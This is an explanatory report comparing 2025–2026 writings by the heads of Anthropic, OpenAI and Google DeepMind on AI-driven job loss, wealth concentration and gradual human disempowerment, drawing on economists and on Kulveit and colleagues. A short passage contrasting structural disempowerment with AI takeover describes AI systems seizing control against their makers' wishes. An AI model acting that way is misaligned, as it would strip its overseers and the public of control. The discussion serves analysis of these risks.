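# What the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025–2026 about job loss, economic power and human agency

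## Structural disempowerment and the texts compared here

If AI comes to do most of the work people are now paid to do, people may lose only their wages, or they may also lose their say in how society is run. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies wrote and spoke about mass job loss, the concentration of wealth and power, and what people would do with their lives once machines did most things better. They are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

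Job displacement, the more familiar concern, means that workers lose jobs and wages because AI does the work. It is "enduring" if new jobs do not replace the lost ones. Structural disempowerment, which many researchers call gradual disempowerment, means that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that influence. This can happen without a revolt or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the argument at length before any of the texts compared here appeared.

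### Why institutions have served people

Markets, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these systems serve people now. People influence them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

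The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working, and firms make what people want to spend it on. Work also gives people economic leverage. A firm bargains with its workers because it loses money when they strike, and a government has to care about a population whose work pays for it.

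Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines could not do. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may differ because it could both choose the sum and do it, and so compete with people across nearly all mental work. Workers would then no longer receive most of the income, and production would shift to serve whoever did.

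This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human checks loses ground to competitors that don't. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers and barely apply to AI. People who expect machines to master a skill stop learning it, which makes the machines more necessary. Wages might rise at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from other economists' simulations, pay grows for a while and then collapses before AI has taken over the last tasks. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test early.

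States depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed governments to become more inclusive, because a state that needs educated workers and a willing army has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or let the regime fall. If AI systems produced most of the taxable output and did most of the policing and administration, these restraints would weaken together. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to advise on, draft and carry out laws, and voters would have less and less that they could withhold from the state.

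The nearest existing parallel in the paper is the "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. This evidence is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so such income does not by itself undo established institutions. But Norway also still needs its workers, and no country has ever managed without most of its people. Pensioners also raise doubts about the argument, since most of them do no paid work and politicians still court them. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that pensioners' votes are secure partly because the officials and soldiers who would have to cancel them are citizens too. The least settled step in the argument is probably whether voting rights would survive in a state that needed neither workers nor soldiers.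 That step rests on historical analogy.

Ideas, customs and stories have always needed human minds to carry them, and a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss, and some people already describe them as close friends. As these systems take over more of the making and spreading of culture, that limit would weaken, because ideas could flourish by suiting the machines or by exploiting human weaknesses very efficiently. People might not feel this as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways thrive with the help of modern tools while they have little influence in the states around them.

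### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems works equally well in both directions. The state can keep companies in check through regulation, and public opinion can restrain the state, but companies can also shape both. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Firms that gain by replacing people with AI would have the same motive and more money, and each political success would bring them even more.

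Kulveit and colleagues' most pointed example concerns redistribution. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their work for revenue. Economic leverage shifts to the state because citizens now rely on its payments. The problem of an economy that does not need people becomes one of keeping the goodwill of a state that does not need them either. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

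They also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or state payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is easy to mistake for success, since growth is high and living standards may not fall. It is also hard to undo, because people usually correct a society's course through votes, strikes, protests and purchases, which would have lost their force.

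*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a fair objection to treating the sequence as inevitable. Mass unemployment could cause political upheaval or a collapse in demand, and either might halt the spread of AI well before the later stages.

Structural disempowerment also differs from the two dangers that usually dominate discussion of AI and power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control themselves, typically in a sudden move against their makers' wishes. In a human coup, a person, company or government uses AI to seize power. Amodei devotes a section of *Policy on the AI Exponential* to this second danger. Structural disempowerment requires neither event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*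 (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It does allow for a final shock that turns accumulated weakness into catastrophe, but the argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not require such a shock.

### Six tests

Kulveit and colleagues state their case as six claims about social systems in general. The tests below rearrange that case so that readers can compare an essay or interview with it. Kulveit and colleagues did not select or word the tests.

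1. Human labour becomes broadly and lastingly replaceable. The author has to treat AI as a substitute for most human work and expect enduring displacement. A forecast of some painful years followed by new jobs falls short.
2. People lose economic leverage. Lower incomes are not enough. The author has to see that employers and governments need people less, and that people can therefore demand less.
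3. Political influence falls as a result. A warning about the concentration of economic power, meaning wealth so unequally held that a few people or firms can steer government policy, goes part of the way. The full claim is that ordinary people lose influence because nobody depends on their work.
4. Culture and everyday decisions pass to AI. This covers art, news, advice and companionship, and also decisions inside companies, courts and ministries. It bears on human agency, people's ability to make choices that matter, in their own lives and in how society is run.
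5. These losses reinforce one another without a rogue AI or a villain. Ordinary competition among firms and states has to be enough to drive them.
6. The change is hard to reverse, and income alone does not cure it. An author who offers a basic income as a complete answer does not meet this test.

The tests measure only how closely a text describes this particular harm, so a text can fail one without being wrong. Someone who expects plenty of new jobs has no reason to describe what happens when people's work loses its value, and may turn out to be right about the jobs.

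### The texts

Amodei wrote the most. He discussed job losses in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) and published four signed essays in 2026. The first, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), surveys the risks of advanced AI. The second, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers government policy and appeared in June, when Anthropic also released a separate paper, *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026). The last two, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), concern the speed of AI development. Altman's posts deal with new jobs, labour's bargaining power and access to AI. Hassabis's interviews and post deal with abundance, its distribution and meaning. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy memos as outlines of a new social contract.

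Amodei's site gives at most the month for his 2026 essays, so the exact days in the table come from press coverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) announced the January essay, and *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported the June proposals. The dates of the autumn essays come from Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, and from *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

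| Date | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Amodei, to Axios | Interview |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei | Signed essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| 10 June 2026 | Amodei | Signed essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Company paper, *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Signed essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
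| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Signed essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* |
| February 2025 | Altman | Post, *Three Observations* |
| June 2025 | Altman | Post, *The Gentle Singularity* |
| April 2026 | Altman | Post |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Company policy paper |
| 2025–2026 | Hassabis | Interviews |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Post |

How reliably a sentence shows a chief executive's views depends on the kind of text it comes from. A signed essay gives its author's considered wording. A company paper states the company's position, and its chief executive might put the same point differently or not make it at all. Interviews are the hardest to interpret, because journalists choose what to quote. In the May 2025 interview, Axios paraphrased Amodei's forecast of job losses but quoted his remark on democracy and economic value directly, and the accompanying list of remedies drew on conversations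 with several people. Amodei also hedges more in writing than headlines suggest. He says nothing in the January essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". All three men sell the technology they describe, which gives them motives to exaggerate its power and to play down its harms.

Amodei writes about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Altman and Hassabis speak of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence outperforms the most capable people, even when they use AI themselves. These differences matter especially for the first test, because a machine that matches an average office worker leaves people more to do than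 one that surpasses every expert.

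## Amodei on why AI may replace human labour in general

Amodei's best-known claim about work comes from a May 2025 interview with Axios, which paraphrased him as warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the closest direct quotation, he describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He was presumably speaking loosely about the unemployment rate, since about four in ten American adults already have no job, mostly because they are retired, studying or looking after family.

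*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, repeats the forecast about entry-level jobs but gives no unemployment rate. Amodei wrote in the main text that AI "could displace" half of them and in a footnote that it "will disrupt" half of them. The footnote sounds more certain but is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job may survive in another form. He also left unclear whether the one to five years still ran from May 2025. Anyone checking the forecast would first have to settle these points. He did state that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet and that some critics had overlooked his time range.

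Amodei had been calmer in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on AI's benefits. He expected people to remain useful for a while because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. If AI did 90% of a job better than a person, the person would concentrate on the other 10%, produce far more and probably earn more. AI might even narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers. He added that in the long run AI would become too capable and too cheap for this to last, and that society would then have to rethink its economic arrangements, a problem his 2025 warning placed much sooner.

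### What happened on farms

Some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. In the January essay, he responds by telling the history of farming much as an economist would.

At first, machines made parts of farming easier. A better plough let a farmer work more land in a day, and wages rose with output. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole stages of the work. Farmers did a smaller share of it, but each hour they worked produced more, because people still had to do the rest.

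If a machine takes over nine hours of a ten-hour job, a worker can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take. If the machine does 99% of the work, the worker can finish a hundred. In general, when machines do a share *a* of the job, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which grows faster and faster as *a* approaches 1. The formula no longer applies when *a* equals 1, because no human work remains. Workers can therefore be doing best shortly before they lose the job altogether, much as in the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted.

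Higher output per worker preserves jobs only if customers want the extra output. In the nineteenth century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption because cheaper power increased demand, an effect now called Jevons' paradox. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies it to lawyers. If AI makes each lawyer ten times as productive, legal advice becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and the profession may grow. Amodei thinks the same effect may have raised the number of farmers for a time. But people don't eat ten times as much because food is cheap, so demand for food could not keep up with farmers' productivity forever.

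Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly all the farm work, and farm employment fell steeply. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do today. The people who left found work in factories, and later generations found it in offices. Wages kept rising with the economy, and employment recovered after each disruption. Amodei accepts this history and allows that AI could follow roughly the same course, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

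### Why AI may not follow the same course

AI is improving much faster than farm machinery did. Amodei writes that in two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's newest model at the time, did better on one of Anthropic's engineering interview tests than any human candidate had. Amodei distinguishes writing code from the whole of a software engineer's job, which also includes testing, managing computing resources and revising products. Rapid change hurts more because workers need time to learn new skills and employers need time to create new jobs. Speed makes a painful transition likely, but he concedes that it does not by itself rule out an eventual recovery, so a permanent loss of jobs would need some further cause.

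Amodei thinks AI may replace human labour in general mainly because of the range of things it can do. Tractors were useless in factories, so farm workers could move there. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law all require similar general abilities. If AI took over only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two, but if it took over all three at once, they would have no obvious related field to enter. New occupations may not help either, because AI that matches people's general mental abilities will also be good at the jobs that would normally replace the old ones. Amodei therefore calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". This is the most important step in his argument for structural disempowerment, because a society can lose many particular occupations and still need its people.

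Amodei also thinks AI is overtaking people in order of ability, starting with the least able. In programming it went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. Earlier machines displaced people with particular skills, who could learn new ones. General intellectual ability is harder to change through training, and he fears that people with less of it could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". This fits poorly with his 2024 suggestion that AI might reduce differences between workers.

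The evidence he gives for this worry is thin. He cites the progress of coding models and the precedent of computers, which some economists believe widened wage inequality by favouring skilled workers, though he notes that other economists dispute this. Usage data from Anthropic offer a little support. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, found that people who know a field well succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. McCrory takes this as a sign that AI assists workers more than it replaces them, but an assistant that helps experts most would still widen the gap between them and everyone else.

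His last reason is that AI may also take over the parts of a job that earlier machines left to people. In his example, someone still has to load raw material into a machine that makes widgets. If loading takes 1% of the old effort, workers can make a hundred times as many widgets and keep their jobs. But AI companies look for tasks their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed the fault was inherent. Amodei says companies fix nearly all such weaknesses quickly, often within months. If he is right, the human share of a job could shrink to nothing in years, whereas the change in farming took generations.

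McCrory is less impressed by the pace. He calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning that it does some tasks superbly and others badly. In July 2026 he reported that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue, and that complex work still needed people to direct the system and catch its errors. This is good evidence that gaps remained, but it doesn't show whether they will last. That probably depends in part on how easily people can spot the errors. Anyone can see that a hand in an AI-generated image has six fingers, so companies can easily collect examples to train on. A bad investment or a poor choice of medical treatment may take years to come to light, which leaves companies with much less training data.

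### Slow adoption, physical work and the human touch

Employers may take years to adopt AI that can already do a job. Amodei agrees that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, will be slow in some industries. He therefore allows up to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs, though he suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs may exist in one or two. He thinks slow adoption will only delay job losses. He says businesses are taking up AI faster than any previous technology, and that start-ups can either help slow companies adopt it or take their customers. If they take the customers, people can lose their jobs even though their own employer never automated anything, because a rival with far fewer staff has put it out of business.

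Amodei doubts that displaced office workers could rely on physical jobs for long. Machines already do much of the work in manufacturing and will soon do more of the driving, and powerful AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them. He doesn't estimate how long this would take, which matters because a decade of plentiful work in building and repair would make the transition much easier. He adds that even if AI replaced only mental work, the disruption would still be unprecedentedly large and rapid.

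Amodei is less sure about jobs in which customers value a human touch. Many companies already use AI for customer service, and many people say they find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist because the AI is more patient. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, felt that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers and was better at diagnosing the problem. These are anecdotes about advice, where people mainly want a good answer and some patience, so they are weaker evidence about events such as a school play or a funeral. He accepts that some tasks need a person, but doubts that there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

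### What an hour of human work would be worth

The argument from comparative advantage applies even if AI beats people at every task, including those that need warmth. Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post that first appeared in 2024, gives a textbook example. An investor types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, since the term refers to what a person does least badly among their own options.

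Amodei replies that this logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worthwhile, and wages might be very low even where people still had something to offer. He gives no figures for either effect.

Suppose an hour of computing rents for $20 and does work that would take a person a thousand hours. Each person-hour of that work then costs two cents by machine, so an employer will pay a person at most two cents an hour to do it. If AI is only a hundred times as productive as a person at calming angry customers, an hour's worth of that work costs 20 cents by machine, and a person could earn up to 20 cents an hour by doing that instead. Comparative advantage means that workers do best by choosing the best-paid task open to them, but it does not guarantee a minimum wage for that task.

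Besides the wage, an employer also has to pay for finding the worker, explaining the task, checking the result and making the payment. If AI does the work for *c* and these extra costs come to *t*, the highest wage an employer will pay is *c* − *t*.

| Price of having AI do an hour's human work | Extra cost of dealing with a person | Highest wage for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | None | 2 cents |
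| 2 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 2 cents | 3 cents | None: AI is cheaper than unpaid help |
| $50 | 3 cents | $49.97 |

When AI costs two cents, an extra cost of three cents is enough to end the trade. One minute from a supervisor who earns $20 an hour costs 33 cents, which is more than either of the tasks above is worth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* made the same point about pay, writing that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough pay to eat.

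### The economists' counter-case

The last row of the table shows where many economists would object. The price of AI labour depends on how scarce computing power is and what else people could do with it. In Smith's example, a given amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Using the computing power for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor still sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

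This argument directly challenges Amodei's answer on comparative advantage because, if it is right, AI labour need not be cheap. But it depends on computing being very expensive. In the example with the thousand-fold advantage, a person could earn $20 an hour only if an hour of computing rented for about $20,000, a thousand times the assumed price. At such prices, companies would rush to build more chips. Smith replies that chip factories are extremely expensive and that their cost doubles about every four years. He also argues that abundance would not remove the protection for human workers, because a richer society would demand more from AI and keep bidding up the value of AI's time.

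The second of these replies seems too strong. The price of computing depends on the value of the least valuable job it still does, which can fall as computing becomes more plentiful. On Smith's figures, the human doctor keeps her work only while the computing could earn more than $800 elsewhere. At $800, an AI appointment leaves a gain of $200 after paying for the computing, the same as patients would gain if she worked for nothing. Below that price, she cannot compete at any wage. Once AI has met most of the demand for engineering at $2,000, nothing in the example keeps the price above $800.

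A scarcity of highly capable AI would probably protect many people's jobs for a while. In his January essay, Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses who think about ten times as fast as humans. That is roughly the thinking time of 500 million people, in a world with more than three billion workers, so the AIs' owners would have better uses for them than routine paperwork. But this protection is weak for people who do such paperwork, because a smaller model could do it with far less computing.

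Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar argument using radiology. Software can read a scan, but a radiologist still talks to the patient, consults other doctors and judges whether an abnormality needs treatment. The computing power needed to take over those conversations could instead read thousands of other scans. This bears on Amodei's claim that AI fills its own gaps, because the example depends on people keeping the work around the scan. They would keep it only while computing is scarce or AI remains poor at conversation and judgement.

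A more formal version of the debate concerns bottlenecks, meaning tasks that hold back everything else. If people must do the one step of a process that AI cannot, that step limits total output and its price rises. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models what happens when computing can in principle do every kind of work and its supply keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or its value rises without limit, as is likely true of energy, logistics and science. Work is "supplementary" if growth can continue without more of it, as may be true of hospitality, crafts or live performance.

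In this model AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not prevent this. If people specialised in half of the essential tasks and machines in the other half, the machines' output would keep growing with the supply of computing, but the fixed human output would limit the whole economy. An economy that makes the most of its resources would therefore use computing for the human half too. People can go on working alongside the machines, but their pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, which is the general form of the two-cent rule. Bottlenecks therefore challenge Amodei's claim about gaps only during the transition. In that period, workers in tasks that AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, but they may lose it suddenly once AI can do those tasks.

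Restrepo nevertheless reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about average pay than Amodei does. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, although particular workers may lose badly. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If that were more than they earned in the new economy, in an efficient market they would already have moved there.

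This seems to contradict a wage of two cents, but a wage's value depends on prices. If AI makes everything a thousand times more cheaply, two cents buys what $20 used to buy, and a worker who earns 20 cents is much better off. Amodei's remark that wages may be very low would then alarm people more than it should. The danger is in things that do not get cheaper. Restrepo notes that his argument fails if the economy also depends on other limited resources, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. Land and energy are the obvious candidates, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both.

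Smith takes this danger, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, seriously. Cars displaced horses partly because city land and the effort of caring for horses had become more valuable for other uses, and he thinks the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy in the same way. He expects governments to prevent this, and the 2026 version of his post suggests laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. He grants that wages have risen alongside automation for two centuries, but argues that AGI could break the pattern by adding so many machine workers that labour becomes abundant while other inputs to production remain scarce. Wages could then fall below what people need to live on.

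A different objection to Amodei's claim about the breadth of AI's abilities is that some tasks may always be too complex for the machines of the day. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as a large set of tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually mastering harder ones. If there are enough very complex tasks, and no upper limit on complexity, people always have something left to do and wages may rise for ever. This helps only if people can do the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and powerful AI as Amodei defines it would leave few such tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do, which economic theory cannot settle.

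Demand for human services is the best reply to Amodei's doubts about the human touch. Smith points out that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich customers would hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut. Restrepo also thinks that people may keep working in hospitality and entertainment, but he expects those jobs to be stable without wages rising, because computing could replace workers who charged too much. He assumes that enough computing can make up for any missing human quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. Probably few would. A concert is different, because some of the audience wants to see a person play, and no amount of computing provides that. Where customers insist on a human being, the threat of replacement no longer limits wages. Nobody knows how much of its spending a very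 rich society would devote to such services.

None of these economists gives much reassurance about a fast transition. Smith himself warns that workers adapt badly to sudden shifts, and in Restrepo's model pay can fall abruptly if better software arrives when computing is already plentiful. Labour's share of national income also tends towards zero in that model, even as total wages stay above their old level, so people could be better paid than today and still make almost no difference to output.

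### The claim in June 2026

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to soften his position, but mostly he changed the emphasis. At a press briefing on financial services with the JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg presented this as a change of story and wondered whether new evidence or political convenience explained it. But Amodei had made the same calculation in 2024 and again in January, each time as a stage that comes before machines do the whole job. He also told the audience in May that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption".

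In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed in June, Amodei sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He says this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human thinking. He calls enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wants society to do all it can to limit or prevent it. He says Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have, and he expects AI to create new opportunities, including billion-dollar companies that one person can run. If the losses are intrinsic to the technology, though, such efforts could slow them without stopping them.

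The June claim is milder in some respects, since it has no percentage or date and "decent possibility" is weaker than a strong bet. But the two claims are compatible because they are about different outcomes. In January Amodei bet that AI would not follow the course of earlier technologies, and he would have won that bet even if a terrible shock were followed by a full recovery. He allowed that the labour market might eventually adapt. In June he gave a lower probability to a worse outcome, lasting job losses.

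One sentence in the January essay goes further than anything Amodei wrote in June: "in the end AI will be able to do everything". Its only hedge is the general one at the start of the essay. He was somewhat less confident in June, but his reasoning had not changed, since a footnote refers readers to the January essay for the full argument. In that footnote he writes that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways in which labour markets recover. He had conceded in January that pace alone would not prevent a recovery, so the case for lasting job loss still depends on his claim that AI can replace people in nearly everything they do.

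## Amodei on economic leverage, concentrated wealth and human purpose

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracy might stop working if AI could replace people in nearly everything they do. He raises this in a passage on the "economic concentration of power" and treats it as a separate problem from job displacement and from inequality as such.

Earlier in the essay, Amodei discusses how people might lose power to AI systems, or to governments that use force. He then describes "another kind of disempowerment" that doesn't require force. In this scenario, wealth becomes so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy, and ordinary citizens have no influence because they lack economic leverage.

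Amodei argues that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, which gives ordinary people leverage. If AI removes that need, people lose their leverage, and the "implicit social contract of democracy" may fail. He does not explain how the backstop works. Presumably elections, courts and newspapers protect people from day to day, but a government that ignored all three would still need people to work and pay taxes.

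The words "as a whole" matter because most workers have little leverage on their own. An employer who loses one cashier can already hire another, but no employer or government can yet replace all its workers at once. A machine that did only accountants' work would reduce only accountants' leverage, so the argument holds only if AI becomes the general substitute for human labour that Amodei expects.

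His definition also joins two conditions that could occur separately. A country might have vast private fortunes while its factories still depended on millions of workers. Or a state might own all the AI and pay every citizen the same income, so that no citizen was especially rich or had any leverage. Amodei does not discuss the second case.

### From the 2025 interviews to the January essay

Amodei had made much the same argument in two interviews in May 2025. He told Axios that a substantial part of the population might struggle "to really contribute", and that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". Without that, he said, "things become kind of scary". In an interview broadcast by CNN (2025) the next day, he described "an inherent social contract" in which ordinary people have some leverage because they contribute to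 the economy. He said losing it would make democracies harder to run and concentration of power harder to prevent.

Amodei tied people's leverage to contributing to the economy in 2025, and to being necessary to it in January 2026. The later version is more exact, because people can contribute without being necessary. A retired engineer who mends his neighbours' radios contributes something, but no government has to worry about losing his work. In Restrepo's model, people might even earn good wages while making almost no difference to total output. On the January version, they would have little leverage.

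Amodei said on CNN that ordinary people need to keep both their leverage and a means of earning a living. Most people today get both from a job, but people living on state payments or dividends could have an income without leverage. In January Amodei wrote that taxes and philanthropy could help with both job displacement and concentrated power, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that income alone can restore leverage.

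Amodei makes the argument in one paragraph of about 150 words. The full essay runs to 38 pages, according to Axios, or 20,000 words, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). He says he agrees with the concern but need not go into great detail because others have written about it. He doesn't say which institutions would weaken first, how long this would take or what an early sign would look like.

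Amodei says he worries that "it is already starting to happen". His evidence concerns very large fortunes and the ties between technology companies and government. He can hardly have meant that workers had already lost their leverage to AI, because he agrees in the same essay that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does not repeat the leverage argument. He fears that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", and says the main challenge would be to let everyone share in the benefits. He credits the limits on state power to laws and constitutional rules built up over centuries, and does not mention the state's need for its people's work. The essay keeps one related idea, that a government is restrained by its need for human soldiers, because professionally trained soldiers may refuse an unlawful order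 that a fully automated drone army would obey. He presents the loss of this restraint as a danger of someone seizing power and does not connect it with the loss of economic leverage.

### Rockefeller's 2% and the $30 trillion scenario

Amodei measures the concentration of wealth by comparing the largest personal fortune with US GDP. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century, had a fortune worth about 2% of GDP at the time. The same share today would be about $600 billion. Elon Musk already had more than that in January 2026, at roughly $700 billion.

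Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that a fortune is a stock of wealth and GDP is a flow of income, so a fortune equal to 2% of GDP did not mean Rockefeller owned 2% of the country. He defends the ratio as a reasonable benchmark, and it is reasonable for comparing two individuals. But his figures cover only the richest person in each period, so they are not enough to support his conclusion that wealth concentration is already at "historically unprecedented levels".

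He then imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps firms that build products on AI earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. He gets a sense of the revenue from the value of all labour, which he puts at $60 trillion a year, presumably worldwide because it is twice US GDP. If AI took a quarter of that market and charged a fifth of what people cost, its revenue would be

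0.25 × 0.20 × $60 trillion = $3 trillion.

AI would then do work that now costs $15 trillion, and the $12 trillion saved would go to employers or, through lower prices, to their customers. Workers could therefore lose far more income than AI companies earned in revenue. The calculation assumes that demand for labour stays the same, but Amodei thinks demand would almost certainly grow as labour became cheaper.

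A 5% stake in $30 trillion would be worth $1.5 trillion, which is 5% of today's US GDP, or two and a half times Rockefeller's share. But it is unclear whether anyone could own that much, because the main text seems to describe several industries together, while the footnote refers to "a company" that earns the $3 trillion. If ten equal companies shared the $30 trillion, 5% of one would be worth only $150 billion. The "personal fortunes well into the trillions" that Amodei expects would require one dominant company, or owners with much larger stakes.

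Anthropic raised a record sum when it went public in November 2026, and was the first major AI laboratory to do so, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026) reported that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the first day's closing price at $1.8 trillion. A 5% stake would be worth $90 billion at that closing price.

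| Holding | Value | Share of a $30 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic at its first day's close | $90 billion | 0.3% |
| 5% of one of ten equal companies worth $30 trillion together | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| A fortune equal to Rockefeller's share | $600 billion | 2% |
| Musk's fortune in January 2026 | $700 billion | 2.3% |
| 5% of the whole $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 5% |

After one day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 6% of Amodei's $30 trillion and was the seventh most valuable company in the world, behind Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX. By Kommersant's figures, the seven companies were together worth about $22 trillion. This makes $30 trillion plausible for a group of industries, although much of the current total comes from phones, online shopping, rockets and other non-AI businesses. It still looks remote for a single company, which would have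 to be worth nearly six times as much as Apple.

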